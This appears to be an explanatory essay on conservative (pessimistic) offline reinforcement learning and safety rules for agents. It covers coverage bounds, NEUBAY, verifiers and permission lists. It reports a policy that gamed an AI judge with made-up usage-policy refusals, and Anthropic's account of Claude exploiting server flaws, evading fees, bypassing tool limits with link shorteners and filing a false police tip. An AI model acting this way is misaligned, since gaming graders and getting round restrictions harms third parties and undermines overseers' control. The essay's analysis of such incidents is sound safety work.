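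Liu and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments. In one, the small judge reasoned before it gave a score, and the policy learned a strategy almost as simple as the silent teacher's. It refused the request, made up a usage policy against it, and added a note that the refusal was correct. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, these refusals beat replies from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

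## What conservatism costs in performance

A penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking also suppresses useful actions. Planners that use safe models fail to find plans for some solvable problems, and MOReL and MOPO keep simulated robots away from movements that might have worked better. The loss in performance depends mainly on whether the agent's data contain good behaviour, and theorists have worked out this dependence quite precisely.

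### A penalty for scarce data

The simplest setting is a *bandit*, where the agent picks one of several options, called *arms*, and receives a reward, and the choice has no later consequences. *Lower-confidence-bound* learning scores each arm by its average reward in the log minus a penalty that shrinks as the arm's number of trials $n$ grows. The agent picks the arm with the highest score.

Suppose the penalty is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an arm tried $n$ times. One arm has averaged 0.5 over 100 trials, so it scores $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. Another has averaged 0.7 over 4 trials and scores $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$, so the agent rejects it. If single trials vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent knows nothing else about the arms, the rejected arm has about a 65% chance of being better. Eight more trials with the same average would reverse the choice, but an agent that learns from a fixed log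 can't run them.

In this comparison, the penalty makes the agent choose the worse option. It helps when the log contains many rarely tried arms. If the second arm is replaced with 100 arms that are each worth 0 and have been tried four times, the highest of their averages will typically be about 1.25, so an agent that trusts averages picks a worthless arm. An agent with a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ makes the same mistake, because the penalty only lowers that arm's score to $1.25 - 0.5 = 0.75$.

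For a guarantee, the penalty has to grow with the number of arms. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4A/\delta)}{n_a}},$$

where $A$ is the number of arms, $n_a$ the number of trials of arm $a$, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. With 101 arms and $\delta = 5\%$, the penalty is 2.12 after 4 trials and 0.42 after 100. The well-tried arm then wins with a score of 0.08, against about $-0.87$ for the luckiest worthless one.

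Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a one-line proof of what such a penalty achieves. Suppose every arm's true value $\mu_a$ is within $b_a$ of its average $\hat\mu_a$, and let $\hat a$ be the arm the agent picks. Then for any arm $a$,

$$\mu_a - \mu_{\hat a} \;\le\; \mu_a - (\hat\mu_{\hat a} - b_{\hat a}) \;\le\; \mu_a - (\hat\mu_a - b_a) \;\le\; 2b_a.$$

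The first step holds because the chosen arm is worth at least its score, the second because no arm has a higher score, and the third because arm $a$'s average is too low by at most $b_a$. The agent therefore loses at most $2b_a$ compared with arm $a$, however badly the log covers the other arms. If the log contains no trials of arm $a$, then $b_a$ must span the whole range of possible rewards, and the bound guarantees nothing.

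### How much data a good policy needs

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound on the amount of data. Their coverage term, $C^\star$, compares how often the best policy would use each state-action pair with how often the pair occurs in the data:

$$C^\star = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\star(s,a)}{d^b(s,a)}.$$

Here $d^\star(s,a)$ is the share of time, discounted by $\gamma$ per step, that the best policy spends on the state-action pair $(s,a)$, and $d^b(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the data. $C^\star$ is 1 if the data come from the best policy and infinite if they are missing even one pair that this policy uses.

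In a bandit, $C^\star$ is simply 1 divided by the best arm's share of the trials. Chen and colleagues' version of the bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and enough data, the agent loses at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^\star \ln(4A/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the total number of trials. Suppose there are two arms, 10,000 trials and $\delta = 5\%$. If half the trials are of the better arm, the bound is 0.13. If only 5% are, it is 0.40.

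For tasks with many steps, the agent applies the penalty each time it updates a value estimate from its world model. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) established how much data this takes. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's total reward, it is enough to have about

$$N \approx \frac{S\,C^\star}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

recorded steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states. The paper also proves a lower limit of the same form. In Chen and colleagues' version, if $N$ is below a certain constant times this amount, every learning method has at least a 25% chance of missing the target in some environment. A cleverer algorithm could improve the constants and logarithms, but not the dependence on coverage.

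With 1,000 states, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a target within 5% of the highest possible reward, the formula gives 40 million steps when $C^\star = 1$ and 800 million when $C^\star = 20$. But $C^\star$ can be far larger. Suppose the best route passes ten junctions, and the porters take the correct turn at each one half the time and never return to the route after a wrong turn. Only one run in 1,024 includes the correct turn at the last junction, so $C^\star$ is about 1,000.

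Data about bad routes matter much less. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove that for a task with $H$ steps, the loss is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $\Gamma_h$ is the penalty at step $h$ and the average is over the states and actions that the best policy $\pi^\star$ would encounter. If the penalty is 0.1 at each of the 20 steps on the best route, the robot loses at most 4 points, even if the rest of the building is almost unknown. Jin and colleagues separate this loss from the harm that lucky results on other routes would do to an agent without a penalty. Pessimism removes the second problem. The first remains for any method, because it comes from missing information about the best route.

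The hospital cannot calculate $C^\star$ from its log, since that would require knowing the best policy. The learning algorithm can run without the number, but the hospital needs it to tell how much performance it is giving up. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes coverage of a single best policy as arguably the weakest assumption under which an agent can accurately learn the best achievable value. Evaluating many different policies at once generally requires data on every action in every reachable state. A log can therefore be sufficient to produce a good policy but too narrow to show how that policy compares with the alternatives. Steier notes that when $C^\star$ is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

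### When optimism would have done better

Xiao and colleagues question whether these results show that pessimism is the best approach. They studied bandit rules that add a bonus for scarce data, subtract a penalty for it, or use the plain average. With a suitably sized bonus or penalty, all three have the same worst-case loss up to a logarithmic factor. This loss is on the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of trials of the least-tried arm. No rule can do much better in the worst case, because the least-tried arm may be the best or the worst.

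This is compatible with the bounds based on $C^\star$, which guarantee a small loss only when the log covers the best arm well. The worst case includes logs in which the best arm has the least data, and on those an optimistic agent may do better. For example, if the porters have tried every slow corridor many times and the fast ones hardly at all, an optimistic robot picks a fast corridor and a pessimistic one picks the best of the slow ones.

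Pessimism needs only one good arm with plenty of data, whereas optimism needs plenty of data on every arm that is worse than some good one. The first condition is usually easier to meet. If a random five of ten arms have unlimited data and the other five have one trial each, the upper bound on loss is lower for pessimism than for optimism with a probability of at least 99.6%. These are bounds, not actual losses, but Xiao and colleagues' simulations showed the same pattern. With two arms, each rule did better in half the cases, and as the number of arms grew, pessimism soon did better in nearly all of them.

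They also prove that for any rule a designer chooses, there are environments where a different reasonable rule would do better by an arbitrarily large factor. The case for pessimism is therefore strongest when the log comes from people who were already doing the job fairly well. All rewards in this analysis have averages between 0 and 1, so it gives no special weight to disasters.

### Averaging over plausible models

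The main rival approach is to plan for the average of the plausible models instead of the worst, and to let the agent learn which model is right while it works. If $P(m \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the probability of model $m$ given the data, this *Bayesian* agent solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J(\pi, m)\big],$$

where $J(\pi,m)$ is the policy's return in model $m$. The policy can depend on everything the agent has seen since it started, so it can try something, observe the result and change course.

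Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed bandit. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 50%, and the second never appears in the data. An ensemble trained on the data disagreed about ten times as much on the second arm as on the first. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent always picks the first arm. Without a penalty, it briefly tries the second arm and then sticks with whichever seems better.

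Suppose such an agent has 100 turns, tries the unknown arm ten times and then uses the better arm for the remaining 90. If the unknown arm pays 20% of the time, the agent earns 47 points on average, 3 fewer than the conservative agent's 50. If it pays 80% of the time, the agent averages 80 points, 30 more than the conservative agent.

For larger tasks, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, which trains its policy in simulated runs. Each run uses one network from an ensemble of 100 throughout, so the policy has to work out from experience which simulated world it is in. A run stops when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. MOReL penalizes the policy for reaching its HALT state, but NEUBAY adds no penalty for stopping and uses its estimate of the final state's value.

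These runs are much longer than usual. On almost all tasks that last 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of run length was between 64 and 512 steps. Long runs make the agent rely less on the final estimate, which tends to be too high. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 100 points at the end of a run adds 95 points to the value of the starting state if the run lasts five steps, but less than one point if it lasts 500. When Ni and colleagues stopped runs once disagreement reached the 90th percentile of that found in the data, the average score on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

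### NEUBAY against conservative methods

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It achieved the best average score so far on seven of them, although only three of those improvements were statistically significant. For example, it scored 91.3 on a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, using data from a policy trained to imitate human demonstrations. The previous best was 74.1.

Across whole benchmarks, conservative methods still scored higher than NEUBAY. On D4RL locomotion, NEUBAY scored 80.1, close to VIPO's 83.6. The gap was larger on NeoRL, where the data come from less varied policies (64.7 against VIPO's 73.3), and in the ant mazes (28.8 against LEQ's 64.9).

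NEUBAY's results depended on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the other 15, which had medium quality and narrow coverage. This fits the theory fairly well, since pessimism needs data that contain good behaviour.

Adding a penalty to NEUBAY measures more directly how much conservatism lowers performance, because the rest of the method stays the same. The table shows average scores for different penalty weights. At a weight of 1, the agent loses one point of reward for a prediction whose uncertainty is average for the data.

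| Benchmark | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant mazes (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On D4RL locomotion, a mild penalty does not lower the average score, while the strongest lowers it by 23 points. In the mazes, even the mildest penalty removes most of the agent's ability. However, Ni and colleagues chose the other settings to suit the version without a penalty, so the true losses are probably smaller than the table shows. Averages also hide large gains on single datasets. On data from a partly trained hopper, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

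The experiments give mixed evidence on whether NEUBAY works because it learns during use. A version without memory scored 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, slightly below the full method, and 66.8 on NeoRL, slightly above it. In the mazes, removing memory cut the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

### When the first mistake is permanent

In the bandit, the agent loses at most a point on a bad first try and can then go back to the familiar arm. If an error were irreversible, the same brief exploration could leave the agent permanently unable to operate.

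Suppose the hospital robot has 100 trips left and earns 0.5 points per trip in a familiar corridor, or 50 points in all. An unfamiliar corridor has a 70% chance of earning 0.8 points per trip and a 30% chance of wrecking the robot on the first trip. The unfamiliar corridor averages $0.7 \times 80 = 56$ points, so a Bayesian agent with these probabilities takes it. In three hospitals out of ten, this wrecks the robot before the agent can learn of the danger and adapt.

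Designers can change the decision by giving a wreck a large negative reward. At a 30% risk, the robot refuses if the reward for a wreck is below $-20$ points. At a 1% risk, the reward has to be below $-2{,}920$. The golden handcuffs agent relies on the same arithmetic, and its prior always gives some probability to a large loss. An ensemble trained on a log without wrecks may give them zero probability, and then no negative reward is large enough to change the decision. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation during use, and suggest adding uncertainty penalties in safety-critical settings.

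### When imitation is enough

If the porters already do the job well, the hospital could copy them, which requires no rewards or world model. Rashidinejad and colleagues worked out when imitation performs better than pessimistic learning.

In a bandit, imitation means picking the arm that appears most often in the log. If the best arm's share $p$ of the $N$ logged trials is above one half, the expected loss is at most $(4p(1-p))^{N/2}$. With $p = 80\%$ and 100 trials, this bound is about 2 in 10 billion. The bound for the pessimistic learner shrinks only as $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$, which is about 0.11 before constants and logarithms. But if $p$ is below one half, imitation can fail however large the log is. If porters choose the short corridor on only 5% of trips, an imitator never takes it, while a pessimistic learner does once the log contains enough of those trips.

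The size of the penalty determines where the learner falls between these two extremes. With a very large penalty, it picks the most frequent arm in the log, as an imitator would, and with no penalty it picks the arm with the highest average reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of their algorithm is optimal for both kinds of log.

When there are at least two situations to learn about, this conflict disappears. In a bandit with $S$ different situations, the pessimistic learner's expected loss is at most of the order

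$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^\star - 1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

and no method can do much better. With 100 situations and 10,000 trials, the loss is about 0.01 if the log comes from an expert ($C^\star = 1$) and 0.11 if $C^\star = 2$, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With expert data, the learner matches imitation without being told that the data come from an expert. For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved part of the corresponding result and conjectured the rest.

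Pessimistic learning gains little over imitation when the data are uniformly good, but it can gain a great deal when good and bad behaviour are mixed. When Li, Misra and colleagues trained agents on true rewards, ATAC, a pessimistic method, barely beat imitation on expert half-cheetah data but scored almost four times as high as imitation on hopper data from many different policies.

### Collecting the missing data

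The most direct way to recover lost performance is to collect more data where coverage is poor. Suppose the log contains 1,000 trips past the junction, 50 of them through the short corridor. If porters steer the robot through the short corridor 900 more times, the log will contain 950 such trips, and the bound on the robot's loss will fall by a factor of about 4.4. At the old rate of 5%, recording those 900 extra trips would have taken 18,000 more trips past the junction.

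But somebody has to suspect that the short corridor is worth trying. If nobody knows which actions are promising, the agent can try to cover everything it can reach. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) do this in stages in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. First, the agent collects runs to estimate how often different policies would visit each state. It then calculates a mixture of policies that gives good coverage and uses it to collect more runs. Finally, it receives the reward function and trains a pessimistic policy on the data.

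With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per run, the method needs about

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward, ignoring constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a target within 1 point of the best possible total, that is 400,000 runs. The same runs can serve many different tasks, as long as the list of reward functions is not enormous and does not depend on the data. To cover every conceivable reward function, the bound rises by another factor of $S$, to 40 million.

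The formula assumes that every run starts afresh, and the method doesn't limit what the agent does while it explores. A policy that tries to reach every state will also reach dangerous ones, such as the bottom of the staircase. The approach therefore suits simulators and environments that people can reset. Elsewhere, the designers have to remove the dangerous actions beforehand.

Yin and colleagues describe *low-adaptive* exploration as a middle ground between learning from a fixed log and learning continuously. The agent collects data in large batches and changes its policy only a few times, so people can inspect each new policy before the agent uses it. But within a batch, the agent still takes uncertain actions and may repeat a mistake many times before the next update.

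### Fine-tuning on a loss budget

The hospital can start with the pessimistic policy and let the robot improve it gradually instead of exploring everything. One safeguard is to limit the total time lost. Suppose the familiar corridor takes nine minutes, and the hospital requires total travel time to be at most 5% more than if the robot had always used that corridor. After 100 familiar trips, or 900 minutes, the robot can lose up to 45 minutes trying other corridors. If no corridor can take longer than 24 minutes, each trial loses at most 15, so the robot can make three. If one of those corridors takes eight minutes, each later trip through it saves a minute that the robot can use for more trials.

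The hospital accepts a small, known delay for a chance at a permanent improvement. The method depends on the worst-case estimate of 24 minutes being correct. If a corridor might contain a staircase, the possible loss exceeds any budget the robot could build up, so the rule forbids the trial.

Pessimistic value estimates can also make an agent perform worse after it collects new data. Suppose the familiar corridor is worth 5 points, but the penalty has lowered its estimate to 3. The robot tries another corridor worth 4, and after enough trials that corridor's estimate rises to nearly 4. The robot now prefers the worse corridor, and its performance falls until new trips through the familiar one correct that estimate too. Designers can reduce this problem by updating both estimates before they allow the policy to change.

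Steier recommends that developers estimate how well the data cover a new policy before each deployment. If coverage is poor, they report a range for the policy's likely performance and hold it back until they have more data. After deployment, they can calculate a limit on the policy's shortfall for each run and keep the policy in use only while that limit is acceptable. These limits are valid only if their assumptions about the environment are true, and Steier warns that applying a theory of linear models to arbitrary neural-network features can create false confidence.

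### Expanding the permitted set from its edge

When some actions may be fatal, the agent can expand its set of permitted actions in small steps if it can measure how close it is to danger. Suppose the hospital robot carries loads down a ramp, and a sensor measures its *margin*, the number of degrees it could still lean before tipping over. The sensor's error is at most two degrees, and engineers know that each extra kilogram reduces the margin by at most half a degree.

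If $m(x)$ is the measured margin with load $x$, $e$ the largest sensor error and $L$ the largest change per kilogram, a heavier load $x'$ is safe whenever

$$m(x) - e - L(x' - x) \ge 0.$$

With 40 kg on board, the robot measures a margin of 12 degrees. The true margin is at least 10, so the robot can safely carry up to 20 kg more. At 60 kg it measures 7 degrees, so it may carry up to 70 kg, and at 70 kg it measures 5, which raises the limit to 76. If the margin keeps falling by a fifth of a degree per kilogram, the permitted load approaches 85 kg in smaller and smaller steps, although the robot would not tip over until about 95. A better sensor could recover the last 10 kg, but more trials of this kind cannot.

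The convex hull in Numeric SAM never extends beyond the loads in the log, because a record of success doesn't show how close the truck came to failing. NOAM goes beyond them but assumes that failed attempts are harmless. Measuring how close the truck came to failing lets an agent learn about heavier loads without an accident.

The risk is that the assumptions are wrong. Unlike Plaut's mentor-assisted agent, this robot has to be told how quickly danger can change between similar situations. If the ramp has a weak board that breaks at 65 kg, the tilt sensor gives no warning, and the step from 60 kg to 70 kg is fatal. Sensor limits may also hold only with high probability. If each reading stays within its limit 99.9% of the time, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one of 100 independent readings will exceed it.

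When the robot moves to a new position, it must also be able to return or continue safely from there. For example, it may be able to descend a steep ramp safely but not climb back up. If a good route lies beyond a stretch of floor that the robot cannot show to be safe, it will never reach that route unless someone carries it across.

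## Conservatism in agents with open-ended actions

The hospital robot chooses from a list of a few dozen actions. Designers can't write such a list for an agent that writes code, browses the web or answers messages, because each action is a piece of text and the agent can write any text. To permit only actions with observed effects, they first have to define when two pieces of text count as the same action.

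### When are two actions the same?

Suppose the hospital also has a software agent that manages its files by writing commands. Under the strictest definition, two commands are the same action only if they match letter by letter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible commands of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only two tokens make sense at each position, about a million commands remain.

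Comparing the text of actions is also an unreliable way to tell whether their effects have been observed. An agent can delete the same folder with a one-line command, a short program or a few clicks, so an action that looks new may have an effect that has already been observed. But if one word is missing from a folder's address, a command that used to delete temporary files may delete the patient archive. Even an identical command, such as "run the clean-up script", can have a new effect after someone edits the script.

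Lifted actions, the templates used in SAM learning, are a better unit. If the agent can act only through tools such as Delete(folder), a few examples may cover every folder. This stops working when a tool has a free-text parameter, like Run(program) or Send(person, message), because observing a thousand harmless programs is little help in predicting what the next one will do. The designers could instead treat two commands as the same if they change the same facts. But the agent would then have to predict what a new command changes before running it, and the rule was meant to avoid relying on such predictions. Estimating how similar two commands are makes the matching less strict, but these estimates have all the weaknesses they have for robots.

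Keyboards and mice cause the same difficulty. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. In each frame, the agent chooses one of 121 mouse movements and can press any combination of 23 keys or buttons, which makes about a billion possible actions. Its dataset contains 2,541 hours of play at 20 frames per second, or 183 million frames, so most of these actions cannot appear in it.

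### Safe steps that combine into harm

Observing individual steps more times doesn't show that a plan combining them is safe. Suppose the hospital's software agent copies the next day's appointment list into a shared folder every evening so that the wards can read it, and deletes the copy in the morning. It has done this 500 times without trouble. When a building contractor needs floor plans, the agent puts them in the same folder and opens it to outsiders for an hour. It has done this 40 times without trouble, always in the afternoon. One day a contractor asks at 9 p.m., and the agent opens the folder while the appointment list is in it, so outsiders can read patients' names and the clinics they attend.

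SAM learning would have prevented this if its vocabulary included the fact "the folder contains patient data". That fact was false all 40 times the agent opened the folder, so the algorithm would have kept its negation as a precondition. A log that records only commands shows the harmful combination as two routine jobs, but a sufficiently detailed description shows it as a state-action pair that has not been observed.

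If the designers include the agent's whole history in the description of the state, no state ever recurs, and a strict rule forbids every action. Testing every combination of commands in advance is also impractical. An agent with 1,000 routine commands can combine them into $10^{15}$ sequences of five, and trying each one once would take 2.7 million years at a million sequences a day. The designers therefore have to decide which facts about the past to keep, and they may not notice that one is missing until it changes the effect of an action.

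### Large world models trained on recordings

A world model doesn't need to have seen every combination if it generalises well. To build the Minecraft agent Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted a world model to the recorded play and then trained the policy entirely inside it. In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An imitator based on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 made the pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds from recordings alone. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to obtain one.

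An earlier version learned by live trial and error. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that all of its Minecraft agents found diamonds within 100 million steps. The two set-ups differ too much for the results to show how much performance the agent loses by learning offline.

Dreamer 4's training objective has no penalty for uncertainty, but other features keep the policy near the data:

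- Simulated runs start from recorded moments.
- A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen imitator of the human players.
- The policy update uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. A wildly overrated outcome therefore pulls on the policy no harder than a slightly overrated one, unlike in ordinary KL-penalised training.
- The researchers trained the agent partly on a selection of successful recordings, but left these out when fitting the game's dynamics, to avoid making the model too optimistic.

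These measures helped the agent to play well. They are weak evidence about safety, because a fatal mistake in Minecraft costs one game.

Hafner and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict the effects of actions in places for which its training data included no key presses. Minecraft has an ordinary world, the Overworld, and two others, the Nether and the End, which look very different. The model learned from video of all three but received the players' actions only for the Overworld. In the other two, its predictions achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement that a full record of actions brings, depending on the measure of image quality. In an earlier experiment without any video of the Nether, its predictions there were poor.

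A strict rule would forbid every action in the Nether, since none appears in the log. Most of that caution would be unnecessary, but some actions do have different effects there. For example, a bed lets the player sleep in the Overworld but explodes when used in the Nether. The test averaged image quality over clips of 16 frames, less than a second of play, so a model could score well on it while wrongly predicting what a bed does in the Nether.

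### Tasks that arrive after the data

General agents also receive tasks that nobody anticipated when collecting the data. *Zero-shot* reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed dataset, then gives it a reward function with no chance to practise. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard method overestimates the value of unseen actions for every task. Its value estimates rose as the dataset became smaller and poorer, even though the resulting policies performed badly.

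Jeen's remedy applies the idea of CQL to all tasks at once by lowering the values of actions missing from the data. In one demonstration, Jeen removed every leftward movement from a maze dataset and asked for policies that reach two different goals. The standard method reached neither, but the conservative one reached both by combining the remaining movements. Across a larger set of simulated tasks, the conservative versions did better overall, and their advantage grew as the dataset shrank.

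Conservatism can therefore help an agent do new tasks if they require only familiar actions. It doesn't teach the agent unfamiliar ones, and Jeen's attempts to improve the agents afterwards with 250,000 steps of live experience produced no consistent gain. How much this matters for general agents depends partly on whether the world can be modelled accurately, which Jeen describes as disputed. Some hold that the world will always be too large and complex for that, while others hold that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If the first group is right, a general agent will keep encountering situations that its data do not cover.

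### Predictions in words and symbols

Language agents can predict consequences in words. Before the software agent opens the folder, a language model can describe what would happen, and the agent can drop the command if the predicted result includes a leak. The model has learned from a lot of text about folders and permissions, so it may be right about a command the hospital has never run. But no one has checked the prediction against the hospital's own servers, so even a convincing prediction doesn't count as an observation of the command's effect.

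False alarms also add up over a long job. In the CAPSafe tests, GPT-5-mini flagged 16% of safe actions. If its errors were independent, a harmless job of 20 steps would finish without a false alarm only 3% of the time. A judge that sees one command at a time would probably also miss the leak from the shared folder.

Software agents have a large advantage over robots because designers can copy much of their environment. The hospital can run a new command on a copy of its file server, compare the result with the prediction, and add the command to the log before anyone uses it on the real server. This turns many unobserved actions into observed ones at little risk. Testing on a copy doesn't work for emails, payments or other people's websites, because the effects that matter happen outside the copy.

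Symbolic action models offer stronger guarantees, but their input must be facts rather than raw images or text. If a vision system reads 50 facts from each camera image and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, about one state in 20 will contain an error. A single error can be enough to invalidate SAM learning's guarantee.

Text may be more useful as a source of extra restrictions. If the lift's manual gives a weight limit, a language model can add "the load is below the limit" to the preconditions, even if the log doesn't record weight. A mistaken restriction makes the planner solve fewer problems, but it never makes a sound model unsound, provided the robot can measure the load. Removing a precondition because a language model advises it is far riskier, since a single wrong removal can make a plan fail.

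### A verifier between the agent and the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for highly capable agents that adds two parts to a world model. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* must show that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either by proving it or by bounding the probability of a violation.

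The world model has to include every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, *overapproximate* it, that is, allow for more outcomes than can really occur. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This prediction is inexact but can still be true, and it is enough to prove that a part that overheats at 60 degrees will not overheat.

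For the shared folder, the specification could be that no outsider can ever read patient data, and the world model could assume that outsiders read everything in an open folder. The verifier would then reject the 9 p.m. command because the appointment list is in the folder, even if no data had leaked before and the contractor would never have looked at the list.

Engineers using this framework can justify an action without having observed its effects, by reasoning from physics or from the way a program works. Adding an observed-effects rule would require the world model to allow an action to lead to any state if nobody has observed or derived what it does. The verifier could then prove nothing about the action and would reject it, much as MOReL sends unknown actions to HALT. This protects the hospital if the people who wrote the model forgot a command, but not if they included the command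 and forgot one of its effects.

Overapproximation makes long plans harder to verify because the possible errors add up. If each movement can leave the robot up to 10 cm from its predicted position, the possible error after 50 movements is 5 metres, which is more than the width of a typical corridor. Unless the robot measures its position along the way, the verifier has to reject the plan, even though the robot would almost certainly have arrived.

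### Has the problem only moved?

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues for extreme skepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson's examples include the Perseverance mission to Mars, where verification covered the landing software but not the physical landing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says of the problem that the framework has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

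*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, and mainly replies that an overapproximation can be sound without being complete. It also suggests a monitor that compares predictions with observations and hands control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. In one version, the verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. This is much easier than verifying a whole plan, and it suits a robot that can stop, but there is no comparable backup for an email that has already been sent.

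According to the reply, today's formally verified systems are admittedly simpler than the ones the framework would need, and building them takes a lot of labour, but AI tools should make the work faster. A comment on Dickson's post adds that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. For the software agent, this could mean replacing Run(program) with a set of narrow tools. The guarantee would then be more realistic because the agent's actions would be less open-ended.

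Some loss of capability may be unavoidable. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. The paper proves that any system that is both safe and trusted will be unable to solve some planning and program-checking problems that a human can easily and provably solve. This rules out a system that is both safe in this strict sense and always at least as capable as people. But the theorem doesn't show that such problems are common, so a safe system could still be very useful.

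### What the rule would have done at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that the company's model, Claude, took on real websites and servers. The report sorts them into four groups and describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal. The table compares these actions with a hypothetical rule that permits an action only if its effects are on record.

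| Unintended action | What the rule would probably do | Useful work the rule would also affect |
|---|---|---|
| Using a software flaw to run commands on a server | Block it, unless the log includes security tests | Authorised security tests; first use of new software |
| Submitting a sensitive form on a real website | Block it only if each website counts separately | The first booking or order on any new website |
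| Getting around a token or fee to reach data | Permit it if the requests look routine | The first download from a source the user has paid for |
| Using link shorteners to get around limits on a web-reading tool | Permit it if each step counts separately | Ordinary short links, if the rule blocks all of them |

A rule that restricts an agent to actions whose effects have been observed depends on how actions are defined. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. If the action is defined as "submit a form", the rule would allow it, because a browsing agent has done that thousands of times. Defining it as "submit a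 form on this website" would block the false tip, but also nearly everything else in the test, because most of the pages would be new.

The log might not have shown the harm either. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later, and found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Until then, a log of what the model could observe would have contained only a completed form, much as the hospital robot's log shows only a completed delivery when a vaccine spoils overnight.

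Getting around a fee raises the same problem as the Crush action in the truck's log. Once a request that avoids the fee has succeeded, its effect is on record and the rule permits it, so the designers have to forbid it separately.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An observed-effects rule would create many more restrictions, and so more opportunities for workarounds. A planner that searches only within a safe action model can't get around the model because it cannot represent a forbidden step, whereas a language agent can keep proposing different text until something passes the check. The use of link shorteners to get around a tool's limits suggests this is a practical concern.

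Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for internal evaluations. This prevents any unobserved effects on outside websites during those tests, but it also prevents the company from observing how the model behaves on those sites.

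### Permission lists and confirmation requests

Many deployed agents already use a cruder version of the rule, a permission list that names the websites, folders or tools an agent may use. Willison (2025) describes a web-reading tool from Anthropic that cannot open addresses the model makes up, and that developers can further limit to chosen websites. Such a list needs no estimate of similarity, and a program outside the model can enforce it. A list that left out the police website would have stopped the false tip.

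A list of permitted websites doesn't distinguish between actions on the same site. Reading a police web page and sending a tip through it have very different effects, so the list should specify which actions are permitted on each website. Lists also don't account for combinations, such as opening a permitted folder that now contains a permitted file. Even a simple rule can have gaps. Willison (2026) reports that someone found a loophole in a rule meant to limit Claude to web addresses from the user or search results.

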